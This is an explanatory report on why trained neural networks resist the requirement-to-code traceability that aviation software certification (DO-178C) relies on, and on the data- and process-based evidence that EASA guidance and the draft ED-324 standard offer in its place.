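# Evidence for certifying machine-learning systems that cannot be fully traced to requirements

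## What safety certification asks for and what traceability does in it

Safety certification is the process by which a public authority confirms that a product meets the safety rules for its kind before it enters service. In civil aviation, the leading authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers every aircraft of a given design, and must supply evidence that the design meets the rules. For software, much of that evidence is records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers call this linking traceability. Machine-learning systems lack such links because they get their behaviour from training data, so engineers and regulators are now working out what other evidence could serve the same purpose.

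Section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations requires that equipment on large aeroplanes work properly and that dangerous failures be suitably rare, but it does not prescribe how to show either. A method that an authority accepts for showing that a product meets a rule is called a means of compliance, and the authorities publish some of these. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets one out for section 25.1309 and describes it as "acceptable means, but not the only means". In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) similarly lets an applicant use an alternative to the published method for software if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for that product. Traceability is part of the published method, so an applicant with other evidence has at least a legal route for offering it.

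### Failure categories and assurance levels

An applicant begins by working out how each function of the aircraft could fail and grading each failure by its effect. The FAA uses five grades and gives an allowed average probability per flight hour for each. Engineers calculate the average probability by dividing the number of times they expect the failure over the life of the whole fleet by the fleet's total flying hours. The grade also determines the assurance level of the software involved.

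| Failure category | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
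| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that systems caused a tenth of them, which left one per ten million flight hours for all systems together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate. The FAA still uses the result because it considers the safety record in service acceptable. An aircraft must also have no single failure that would be catastrophic, however improbable, and the FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

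Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break. Software does not wear out or break, but it can contain mistakes, and every copy contains the same ones. Engineers once found such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but the FAA explains that nobody can list all the states of a complex system or run all the tests. Developers instead use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. They do more of this work where a malfunction would do more harm, and the letters A to E grade it. At level A, developers check more things than at lower levels, and have more of the checks done by someone other than the author. DO-178C, the standard that defines the work for software, attaches no failure rate to the levels, so nobody has measured level A software at one failure in a billion hours.

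The level depends on the use as much as on the software. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe three uses for a hypothetical program that reads airport signs from a camera. If it only reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a mistake is minor and level D is enough. They assign level C if it brakes the aircraft when the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A if it guides a pilotless aircraft along the taxiway.

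### The chain from requirement to test

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same content as ED-12C. The FAA accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The system requirements come from a higher-level stage of development, which usually follows SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023).

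DO-178C sets objectives, which are conditions that the software and its records must meet by the end. It allows more freedom in how to meet them than its reputation suggests. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the FAA to reconstruct the reasoning behind the standard, notes that an applicant may use activities other than those the standard describes if the authority agrees.

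The chain starts with the system requirements assigned to software. Developers refine these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements. One high-level requirement may need several low-level ones. The engineer George Romanski told Wong, in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, that low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from them directly. A compiler then turns the source code into the executable object code that runs on the aircraft. On the testing side, requirements link to test cases, test cases to the procedures for running them, and procedures to results. The *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023), a reviewer's form for DO-178C projects, has a line for each of these links, and the reviewer must confirm that every link runs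 in both directions.

Reviewers trace down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and up from the code to find code that doesn't implement any requirement. Some legitimate requirements have no parent requirement because they arise from a design decision. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and developers must pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

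### An altitude alert, traced

A simplified altitude alert illustrates the chain. It warns the crew when the aircraft drifts from the altitude they selected.

| Item | Content | Traces up to |
|---|---|---|
| SYS-1 | The system shall warn the crew when the aircraft is more than 300 feet from the selected altitude, unless the landing gear is down. | Aircraft function |
| HLR-1 | The software shall turn on the alert signal within one second when measured and selected altitude differ by more than 300 feet and the gear is up. | SYS-1 |
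| LLR-1 | Every 100 milliseconds, compute the absolute difference between measured and selected altitude, in feet. | HLR-1 |
| LLR-2 | Set the alert to true if the difference exceeds 300 and the gear is up. Otherwise set it to false. | HLR-1 |

Four lines of code, run every 100 milliseconds, implement the low-level requirements, and a comment on each line records the link:

```
1  diff = abs(measured_alt - selected_alt);   /* LLR-1 */
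2  alert = false;                             /* LLR-2 */
3  if (diff > 300 && gear_up)                 /* LLR-2 */
4      alert = true;                          /* LLR-2 */
```

The tester writes three test cases from the requirements. In Test 1, the aircraft is 400 feet off with the gear up, and the alert must come on. In Test 2, the aircraft is exactly 300 feet off with the gear up, and the alert must not come on. In Test 3, the aircraft is 400 feet off with the gear down, and the alert must not come on.

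Suppose a programmer trying the program out on a bench added a fifth line to silence the alert whenever the selected altitude is zero, and forgot to remove it. All three tests still pass, but the line is extraneous code because it traces to no requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) notes that such code counts against the applicant in certification even if it works correctly. The usual remedy, described in NASA's handbook page *SWE-052*, is for the team to decide whether it needs the code and, if so, to write the missing requirement.

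Structural coverage would expose the same line by another path. It measures how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests have exercised. Since the tests come from the requirements and not from the code, a piece of code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. The measure comes in three strengths, which Rapita Systems set out in a table credited to NASA:

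- Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. Test 1 alone achieves this for the original four lines.
- Decision coverage means that every branch has also gone both ways, which takes Test 1 and Test 2.
- Modified condition/decision coverage means, in addition, that each condition inside a decision has been shown to change the outcome on its own. Here that takes all three tests. Without Test 3, nobody would have shown that the position of the landing gear makes any difference, and the two weaker measures would still read 100 per cent.

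### What each level adds

Most of this chain does not apply at level D. Holloway and Graydon find that level D software needs high-level requirements that trace to the system requirements, and tests showing that the object code complies with the high-level requirements in normal and abnormal conditions. The tests must cover every high-level requirement. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, tracing source code or structural coverage, and the FAA does not count source code as part of the approved design data at this level.

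Level C completes the chain by adding low-level requirements and source code, with links between them and up to the high-level requirements. It also adds tests against the low-level requirements and statement coverage. Level B adds no links, but it adds decision coverage, several objectives about verifiability and compatibility with the aircraft's computer, and more checks by an independent person. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, for which Hayhurst's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* gives reviewers a five-step method. Level A also requires developers to verify any compiler-added object code that they cannot trace to a source statement.

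The large step is therefore from D to C, where developers must begin to account for what lies between the high-level requirements and the running program. NASA draws a similar line for its own software. For the least demanding classes, its handbook keeps the link from requirements to verification but drops the links from requirements to design and from design to code.

This is why learned systems start at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues checked their sign reader, which uses a trained neural network, against the level D objectives and concluded that it could meet all of them. At level C and above, they found the objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage problematic. The product was hypothetical, they did not cover its integration with aircraft hardware, and no authority had to rule on the result.

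### Four jobs

NASA lists many reasons for tracing, including better communication between teams and easier maintenance. Four uses of tracing matter most to a certifier.

- Showing that every requirement is implemented. A reviewer can follow SYS-1 down to lines 1 to 4 and see that no part of it is missing.
- Exposing unintended function, meaning behaviour that no requirement asked for, such as the silent alert at a selected altitude of zero.
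- Showing that testing was adequate. Every requirement has its tests, and from level C upward the coverage figures reveal what those tests failed to reach.
- Showing what a change affects. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold to 200 feet, the links lead to LLR-2, line 3 and the three tests, while LLR-1 and line 1 can stay as they are. The FAA expects an analysis of this kind whenever a developer modifies software that it has already approved.

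None of these jobs includes making the requirements right. If 300 feet is the wrong threshold, the alert traces perfectly and is still unsafe. Holloway and Graydon stress that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to get the system requirements right. They also report that in many places neither the standard nor its official supporting document explains why meeting a given set of objectives is enough, so their reconstruction had to simply assert that it is. The authorities' confidence in tracing therefore seems to rest more on engineering judgement and long use than on a written argument, which makes it hard to work out how much evidence of another kind would justify the same confidence.

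### Trained models and their operating conditions

Most learned systems in certification are supervised models. Their developers collect examples, each labeled with the right answer, and choose a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. In a neural network, these are arranged in successive layers. During training, a program repeatedly runs the examples through the function, computes a single number (the loss) that measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers use a second set of examples, the validation set, to choose settings such as the size of each shift, and a third, the test set, to measure the trained model's performance. They then freeze the weights, so every aircraft carries the same model and it does not learn in flight.

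To build their sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues generated images with a flight simulator at four airports and kept 500, using 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing. At first the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images. They found that most of the failures came from imprecise labels or too few examples of some condition, so they corrected the data and trained the network again. Average precision then exceeded 99 per cent, against a requirement of 95 per cent, on a test set that also included about 50 real frames from cockpit videos. Because they had used test failures to guide the retraining, that figure probably overstates the network's performance somewhat.

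A result like this holds only for the conditions that the test images represent. Developers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the component to work. The sign reader's requirements, for example, specify normal lighting, clear visibility, and a sign less than 75 metres away and no more than 20 degrees to either side. The domain guides data collection and helps users judge when to rely on the output. Dmitriev and colleagues also tested the network on images from outside the domain, with low light and poor visibility, and passed it if it either read the sign correctly or reported no sign. In service, a person or another system must still detect when the aircraft has left the domain, because a frozen network computes an output for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data.

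## Why a trained model cannot be traced to its requirements

Suppose a developer replaces the four lines of the altitude alert with a small neural network. The requirement HLR-1 and the three tests stay the same. The network has two inputs: `d`, the distance from the selected altitude in hundreds of feet, and `g`, which is 1 when the landing gear is up and 0 when it is down. It computes two intermediate values, called neurons, from these inputs and combines them into a score.

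```
n1    = max(0, 0.9*d + 2.0*g + 0.5)
n2    = max(0, 0.8*d - 1.0*g + 1.0)
score = 1.0*n1 - 0.5*n2 - 4.05
alert = (score > 0)
```

The example is invented, and its nine weights (counting the constants) are rounder numbers than training would produce. In Test 1, with the aircraft 400 feet off and the gear up, n1 is 6.1, n2 is 3.2 and the score is 0.45, so the alert comes on. The score is −0.05 in Test 2 and −2.05 in Test 3, so the alert stays off in both. The network passes every test that the program passed, but tracing can no longer serve any of its four purposes.

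### Finding the requirement in the model

A reviewer could find the 300-foot threshold in line 3 of the program. The network's threshold is 310 feet, and none of its weights is 3.0 or 3.1. All nine weights together determine the threshold, so changing any of them would move it.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) describes the same break in general terms. When a model learns its behaviour, the links from higher-level to lower-level requirements "are broken" because the model itself is the only lower-level description of that behaviour.

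The altitude alert has a complete written requirement, but many functions for which developers want machine learning do not. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body at Texas A&M University, brought together engineers from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the FAA and other organisations to study the problem. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Nobody can write one in full, so developers supply thousands of labelled images, which partly replace written requirements.

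AVSI concluded that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification". It may be incomplete or unrepresentative, and it provides no guarantee about inputs it does not contain. Reviewing the examples by eye is also less reliable than reviewing written requirements, because image changes too slight for a person to notice can alter a network's output. A reviewer may therefore approve a set of images without seeing what the network will learn from them.

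### Unintended function without an extra line

With the gear down, the network's score reduces to 0.5 × d − 4.05. This is positive whenever the aircraft is more than 810 feet off, so the alert comes on, although the requirement allows it only with the gear up. Training would not have corrected this error if none of the gear-down examples went beyond 800 feet.

The forgotten bench-test code in the original program was a separate line that a reviewer could find and delete. The network's false alert comes from the same nine weights as its correct alerts, so it has no separate part that a reviewer could delete. Cofer, an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, explains more generally in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that layers, neurons and weights are not design choices that trace back to specific requirements. AVSI likewise found that engineers cannot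 trace a network back to its requirements, so they cannot use tracing to show that it has no unintended function.

Simple algebra is enough to find the fault in a network with nine weights, but networks for real tasks are far larger. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, estimates that a network for detecting objects in 12-megapixel images can have about 100 million parameters.

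Some researchers have looked for links inside the network anyway. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) proposes linking neurons to features of the input, in place of links from specification to code. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, look for neural-network equivalents of code and low-level requirements. The idea has some basis, since AVSI notes that early layers of an image network tend to respond to edges and later ones to shapes such as eyes and noses. But an engineer finds such a link after training, by studying what the network has learned. Finding that a neuron responds to eyes doesn't show that anyone required it to, or that it does nothing else.

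Another partial remedy is pruning, in which engineers remove the weights that contribute least to the output. AVSI compares it to deleting dead code and reports that engineers can often remove more than 90 per cent of a network with little loss of performance. A smaller network probably leaves less room for unintended function, but the weights that contribute most remain, and some of them may produce the wrong behaviour.

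### Full coverage from a single test

Test 1 runs every line of the network's code and gives both neurons a value above zero. This one test completes statement and neuron coverage, but the network still gives a false alert when the gear is down.

In the original program, leaving out Test 3 left a gap in modified condition/decision coverage. The network has no condition for the gear. It multiplies `g` by a weight whether the gear is up or down, so leaving out Test 3 leaves no gap in its coverage figures. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, for neural networks generally, a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. Cofer adds that the figures do not reveal unintended behaviour or missing requirements, which coverage was meant to find.

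Researchers have proposed coverage measures specific to neural networks. Pei and colleagues (2017) defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. In a large network, one test may leave many neurons at zero, so this measure can start well below 100 per cent and leave room for improvement. AVSI reviewed this paper and two related ones and found them useful for generating test inputs that expose errors. It also found that each paper took its own approach to coverage, with too little connection to established measures such as decision coverage. A more basic difficulty is that an inactive neuron does not suggest a missing test or requirement as an unused branch in a program does, because programmers write each branch for a purpose but do not assign purposes to individual neurons.

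### A small change that spreads

In the program, the links showed exactly what lowering the threshold from 300 feet to 200 would affect. To make the same change in the network, the developer adds an example in which the aircraft is 250 feet off with the gear up and the alert should come on. That example currently scores −0.30, so the network gets it wrong.

The loss is how far the score falls short of 1. One training step moves each weight by 0.01 times its effect on the score. In this example, the weight on `d` in the first neuron has an effect of 2.5, so it rises by 0.025.

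| Part of the network | Weights before | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|
| n1 (distance, gear, constant) | 0.9, 2.0, 0.5 | 0.925, 2.01, 0.51 |
| n2 (distance, gear, constant) | 0.8, −1.0, 1.0 | 0.7875, −1.005, 0.995 |
| Score (n1, n2, constant) | 1.0, −0.5, −4.05 | 1.0475, −0.48, −4.04 |

All nine weights have changed. The score for the new example is now 0.08, so the alert comes on, and the threshold with the gear up has fallen from 310 feet to about 236. But the false alert with the gear down now starts at about 674 feet instead of 810. The new network is therefore wrong at 700 feet with the gear down, where the old one was right, even though the added example had the gear up.

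Developers can retrain some layers of a model and hold the rest fixed, but every input still passes through the retrained layers, and nobody can tell from the list of changed weights which behaviour has stayed the same. AVSI therefore recommends certifying a model again after any retraining. The FAA also requires safety assurance for each new version, but it wants future methods to keep that work in proportion to the revision. An analysis of what a change affects would normally determine how much work is needed.

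### Randomness is a separate problem

A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, so blaming randomness for the loss of traceability is a mistake, though a common one. The small network above returns 0.45 in Test 1 every time it runs. The FAA's roadmap accordingly describes models that no longer learn in service as "fixed and deterministic", and Bezzecchi and colleagues write that their outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". Zietsman nevertheless argues that aviation's tracing rules break down because AI systems are non-deterministic, and points to models that draw their outputs at random.

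AVSI is more cautious, saying that claims of repeatability may not be trustworthy where engineers do not fully understand a network's internal states. This seems to conflate repeatability with understanding, since a fixed series of multiplications and additions gives the same result whether or not anyone can interpret it. The hardware can cause small differences, however. If a parallel processor adds numbers in a different order from one run to the next, rounding can change the last digits, and a score very close to zero could then change sign. Engineers can test for this and choose hardware that avoids it.

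Learned components are statistical in a different sense, because developers measure their performance as a rate over many inputs. A sign reader that misreads one image in a hundred normally misreads the same images every time.

Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, often add randomness. The network computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a separate step draws one of them, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a developer replaces the draw with a rule that always takes the most probable piece, the output becomes largely repeatable, but the weights still do not trace to any requirement. By contrast, an ordinary program that waits a random time before resending a message can be fully traced, because a requirement can call for the random wait and a line of code can implement it.

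### How the industry has described the gap

AVSI's group concluded that machine learning removes the basis engineers now use to assure individual pieces of software. It judged that a learned component should still meet the intent of existing standards but also needs further evidence. The group also expected the loss of confidence to affect the rest of the aircraft. Manufacturers often run the same software on several computers to survive a hardware failure. They assume that development assurance has made the software good enough, which may not be true of a learned model.

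SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aeronautics in 2019. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assesses whether current aerospace standards suit how developers build learned systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee found that the standards were not designed for specifications in the form of data, which do not fit easily with the usual practices for capturing requirements, tracing them and describing a design. It also warned that gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional verification is less likely to detect.

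In August 2025 the committee, then drafting a standard for learned components, described the gap again for the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee explained that in machine learning the machine develops the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to what the function needs to do. By this account, the gap is in the part of the chain that DO-178C adds at level C.

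### What can still be traced

Requirements for the component as a whole are still traceable. Cima and colleagues describe a process in which engineers allocate system requirements to hardware, software and the machine-learning component, and later verify each against its own requirements. Engineers can therefore link HLR-1 to the altitude network as a unit and to its tests. For perception, tracing from the system to the component is less settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says a key remaining challenge is to trace from the conditions in which the whole system operates to the learned component's operational design domain, and from there to the networks inside it.

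Developers can also trace where the data came from and how they used it. Cima and colleagues write that in machine learning "data and code drive the function instead of code only", so the data needs the kind of control that source code already gets. AVSI's proposed process has reviewers record how the training, test and verification data trace to the requirements. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) asks whether a car maker could go further and link a requirement such as stopping for pedestrians to the images, perhaps a million, that trained the network. Such a link would show that the developer had supplied relevant examples, but not what the network had learned from them.

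A third kind of record, the training configuration, includes the network's structure, the training settings, the software versions and any random starting values. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants developers to document the whole path from raw data to delivered model, so that auditors can tell exactly how each version arose and look for the cause of a fault. For the altitude network, an auditor with a complete record could repeat the training step and obtain the same nine new weights, but could not learn from the record that the false alert had moved to 674 feet.

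The code that runs the model is ordinary software, so developers can trace it in the usual way, but only as far as the description of the model. The FAA says explicitly that this trace does not reach the higher-level requirements. A test can confirm that the aircraft's computer calculates 0.45 where the trained network did, but a perfect copy will also reproduce the false alert. The test still matters because developers often alter a network to fit the aircraft's hardware, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that a model keep its guaranteed performance through such changes.

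### Irrelevant or required?

The FAA's roadmap says that a network's weights "cannot be traced to higher level requirements". Cofer's 2023 slides make the same point, calling traceability objectives "irrelevant" for learned models. His later paper with Bezzecchi and Fabre reports that the FAA will require applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements, but the roadmap contains no such demand. The paper attaches it to a principle about not treating AI as a person, under which the roadmap discusses who is responsible for a system's behaviour.

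They agree about the inside of the model, and much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the word "traceability". Cofer means links from a requirement to particular neurons, weights or lines of code. Bezzecchi and colleagues also use the word for EASA's records of data and training, which Cofer's argument does not address. The two positions may still differ on what should happen to the objectives. Calling them "irrelevant" suggests setting them aside for the model and looking for unintended behaviour by other means, while the FAA says that new assurance methods may include "a framework for the traceability and validation of AI-based software". The roadmap does not specify what such a framework would link, so it is hard to tell how far apart the positions are.

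### Networks that copy a known function

The problem is much smaller when a network replaces an existing algorithm or table, which developers do to save memory or computing time. Collins Aerospace's network for recommending cruise levels, for example, replaces an algorithm that needs heavy computation. The FAA lists this use of networks, to replace equations that are too slow to solve in flight, as one of three to study first. Cofer thinks developers may be able to show that a replacement network has no unintended function.

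The original supplies the right answer for every input, so any difference beyond an agreed tolerance is an error. The four-line altitude program can serve as such a reference for the network. Comparing the two at every whole foot from 0 to 2,000, with the gear up and then down, takes 4,002 cases. The original network is wrong in 1,200 of them: ten with the gear up, from 301 to 310 feet, and 1,190 with the gear down, from 811 feet upward. After retraining, the developer can change the threshold in the reference program and run the comparison again. The weights still cannot be traced to requirements, but the reference program can, and the comparison links the network's behaviour to that program.

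The number of cases to compare grows rapidly as inputs are added. With five inputs and 100 values for each, a full comparison takes ten billion cases. Even then, it doesn't show how the network behaves between the tested values. Cofer suggests calculating how far the output can move between them or, for simple functions, rounding each input so that the network receives only values in its training data. The reference may also be wrong, in which case the network will copy the mistake. Developers use machine learning to find runways or other aircraft in camera images because nobody has managed to write an algorithm that does it, so these tasks usually have no reference to copy.

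## Evidence from the development process and the data

Developers can trace a model's training data and settings to requirements, even though they cannot trace the resulting weights. EASA builds on this in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, March 2024), a concept paper that tells applicants what to expect before binding rules exist. The paper's nearest replacement for tracing is learning assurance, defined as all the planned and systematic work a developer does to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting system should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope well enough with new or disturbed inputs.

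Learning assurance applies to a machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and their data processing, treated as one unit. For the altitude network, the constituent would include the code that converts feet into hundreds of feet.

The traceability chain in DO-178C runs from requirements to code, while in learning assurance it runs from the operating conditions to requirements on the data, then to the data sets, the trained model and the model on the aircraft's computer. Most of these links work much as they do in ordinary software. The link between the data sets and the trained model is the weak one, because it doesn't show what any weight is for.

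### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing going up the right. EASA joins two Vs to make a W. In the first V, the developer prepares data, trains a model and tests it on a development computer. In the second, the developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, tests it again and integrates it with the rest of the system. Conventional development assurance still applies at the top of the W, where engineers set requirements for the constituent and later verify them.

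EASA gives each step numbered objectives. The main ones up to the conversion of the model are these:

| Step | What the developer must do | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Define the constituent's conditions and trace them to those of the whole system | DA-03 |
| Data requirements | State the origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness, representativeness and independence that the data need | DA-04 |
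| Derived requirements | Pass requirements that arise during data work or training to the people who assess system safety | DA-08, DA-09 |
| Data sets | Collect, label and prepare the data, split them into three sets and verify them against the data requirements | DM-01 to DM-07 |
| Training plan | Describe the model, and set the loss function, training settings and acceptable performance | LM-01, LM-02 |
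| Training | Record the results, show that training is reproducible and assess changes such as pruning | LM-05 to LM-07 |
| Generalisation | Give a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data, then check it on the test set | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Trained model | Test performance, compliance with requirements, and behaviour under noise and adverse conditions | LM-09, LM-10, LM-12, LM-13 |
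| Conversion | Identify every change made for the aircraft's hardware and check its effect on behaviour | IMP-04 |

Developers often go back to an earlier step, such as correcting the data and training again after test failures. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set, because the old one may no longer be independent. By that standard, Dmitriev and colleagues would probably have needed fresh test images for their sign reader.

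### Runway images at dusk in rain

Suppose a system finds the runway in a camera image and shows it to the pilot during an approach, and its operators want to use it at dusk in rain. EASA would put that condition in the operational domain, its name for the conditions in which the whole system operates. The constituent has its own operational design domain, which is usually more detailed. It adds conditions that affect the camera, such as blur from vibration, and may cover a narrower range of weather.

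| Item | Content | Traces up to |
|---|---|---|
| OD-4 | The system operates at dusk in rain. | Intended use |
| ODD-4 | The sun is 0 to 6 degrees below the horizon, rain falls at up to 10 millimetres an hour, and the runway is up to 3 nautical miles away. | OD-4 |
| DQR-12 | The test set has at least 300 real images for every combination of light, rain and distance, and none from an approach that supplied training or validation images. | ODD-4 |
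| TEST-3 | The test images, each with its flight, time, weather record, label and processing history. | DQR-12 |

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the range of each condition into bands and counting the examples in every combination. For the runway finder, the count might come out like this:

| Light and weather | Under 1 nautical mile | 1 to 2 nautical miles | 2 to 3 nautical miles |
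|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 2,500 | 2,300 | 2,400 |
| Day, rain | 720 | 650 | 700 |
| Dusk, dry | 510 | 480 | 520 |
| Dusk, rain | 330 | 310 | 40 |

The set has too few images of distant runways at dusk in rain, which is clear only when the three conditions are counted together. Counted separately, each seems to have plenty, with 2,190 images at dusk, 2,750 in rain and 3,660 at the longest distance. The developer could fly more evening approaches or add artificial rain to dry images. EASA allows synthetic data but says that test data should ideally be real, and artificial rain might leave out the drops on the lens.

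If the developer collects 270 more real images, bringing the last cell to 310, the set meets its own completeness requirement but may not be representative. EASA considers a set representative if the developer has sampled the data independently and in the right proportions. If flight records indicate that 2 per cent of approaches take place at dusk in rain, a set of 11,730 images should have about 235 of them, or 78 in each distance band, but this set has 950. A chi-square test, one of the standard statistical tests that EASA recommends for simple conditions such as time of day, would reject the set as unrepresentative.

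The developer can keep the extra images and give them less weight when calculating the overall error rate, but should still report the error rate for each combination separately. If the model misses the runway in 10 per cent of images at dusk in rain and 1 per cent of all others, its weighted miss rate is about 1.2 per cent, which obscures the much higher rate at dusk in rain.

EASA asks that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets, but this does not ensure independence. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points, yet they are so similar that testing a model on one after training it on the other is almost the same as testing it on its training data. DQR-12 therefore separates the sets by whole approach rather than by single image.

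Deciding which conditions to list is harder. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* finds that EASA offers little guidance on turning assumptions about the system into a domain for the constituent. It proposes tables that record the range and distribution of each condition. For a collision-avoidance system, the tables gave a more detailed domain than earlier attempts had, but more detail does not guarantee that the list is complete.

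EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image, so it suggests supplementing the counts with methods that work on the images themselves. One of these, principal component analysis, reduces each image to two or three numbers that capture as much of the variation as possible. When the images are plotted as points, they should fill the space evenly, and a gap may mean that some kind of image is missing. Another method uses a separate program to estimate whether a data set comes from the intended conditions. Developers can test this program on unlabelled images from inside and outside those conditions. Even so, EASA cites the MLEAP project, which it commissioned, as finding that completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement, case by case.

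### Quantified generalisation bounds

A model usually makes more errors on new data than on its training data, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. Objective LM-04 asks the developer for a bound on it, meaning a number that the gap will stay below with a stated probability. EASA gives one formula from statistical learning theory:

```
gap < sqrt( (d * ln(2N/d) + ln(1/delta)) / N )
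```

Here N is the number of training examples, delta is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the model type can fit however yes-or-no labels are assigned to them.

With a million training images and a delta of one in a thousand, a simple model with a VC dimension of 10 has a bound of about 0.011, so its error rate in service should be at most 1.1 percentage points above its training error. A network with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for image recognition, has a bound of 0.83, so it could make no errors in training and still be wrong on 83 per cent of new images. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 3.5 billion training images.

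EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. The theory it first offers for meeting its objective is therefore often impractical for large networks, where it is most needed. For now, EASA points developers to bounds calculated from a large, separate test set, which do not depend on the size of the model.

Both kinds of bound also assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the data, so EASA treats the data's completeness and representativeness as preconditions. If an airline flies mainly to airports unlike those in the data, the bound no longer applies, however many images were used to calculate it.

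### The draft standard and the caps on assurance level

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been turning these ideas into an industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Like EASA's guidance, the standard has a W-shaped process and treats the machine-learning constituent as a unit. It keeps the existing standards for systems, software and hardware and adds a layer between them.

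The standard's seventh draft, as described in August 2025 slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to DAL C. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The worked use cases, planned for the second quarter of 2026, are now due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to apply the standard without them.

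EASA's Issue 02 and the draft standard set the same cap for supervised models on aircraft but different caps for air traffic systems. Air traffic systems use separate scales, SWAL and AL, on which lower numbers mean more demanding levels.

| Guidance | Highest level on aircraft | Highest level in air traffic systems |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02, supervised models | C | SWAL 3 or AL 4 |
| EASA Issue 02, unsupervised models | D | SWAL 4 or AL 5 |
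| Draft ED-324, supervised models | C | SWAL 2 or AL 3 |

The draft is therefore one level looser for air traffic systems. A developer could follow it in full for a SWAL 2 tool and still have a product that EASA would not accept under Issue 02. EASA attributes its caps to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives. It plans to revisit the caps as experience grows. For now, it also rules out reducing the assurance level of items inside the constituent.

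On aircraft, the caps exclude any learned component at level A or B. The runway finder might qualify as an aid to a pilot who can see the runway, but probably not as the only guidance for an automatic landing.

### European rules in preparation

EASA's concept papers are not binding, so the agency is also writing rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal sets out detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that act under a person's oversight (Level 2).

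Much of the proposal follows Issue 02. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations will have to trace their data, keep the data sets independent and show that the data represent the operating conditions. The proposal also initially limits how critical a system may be. It does not allow continuous learning in service, so a developer must retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

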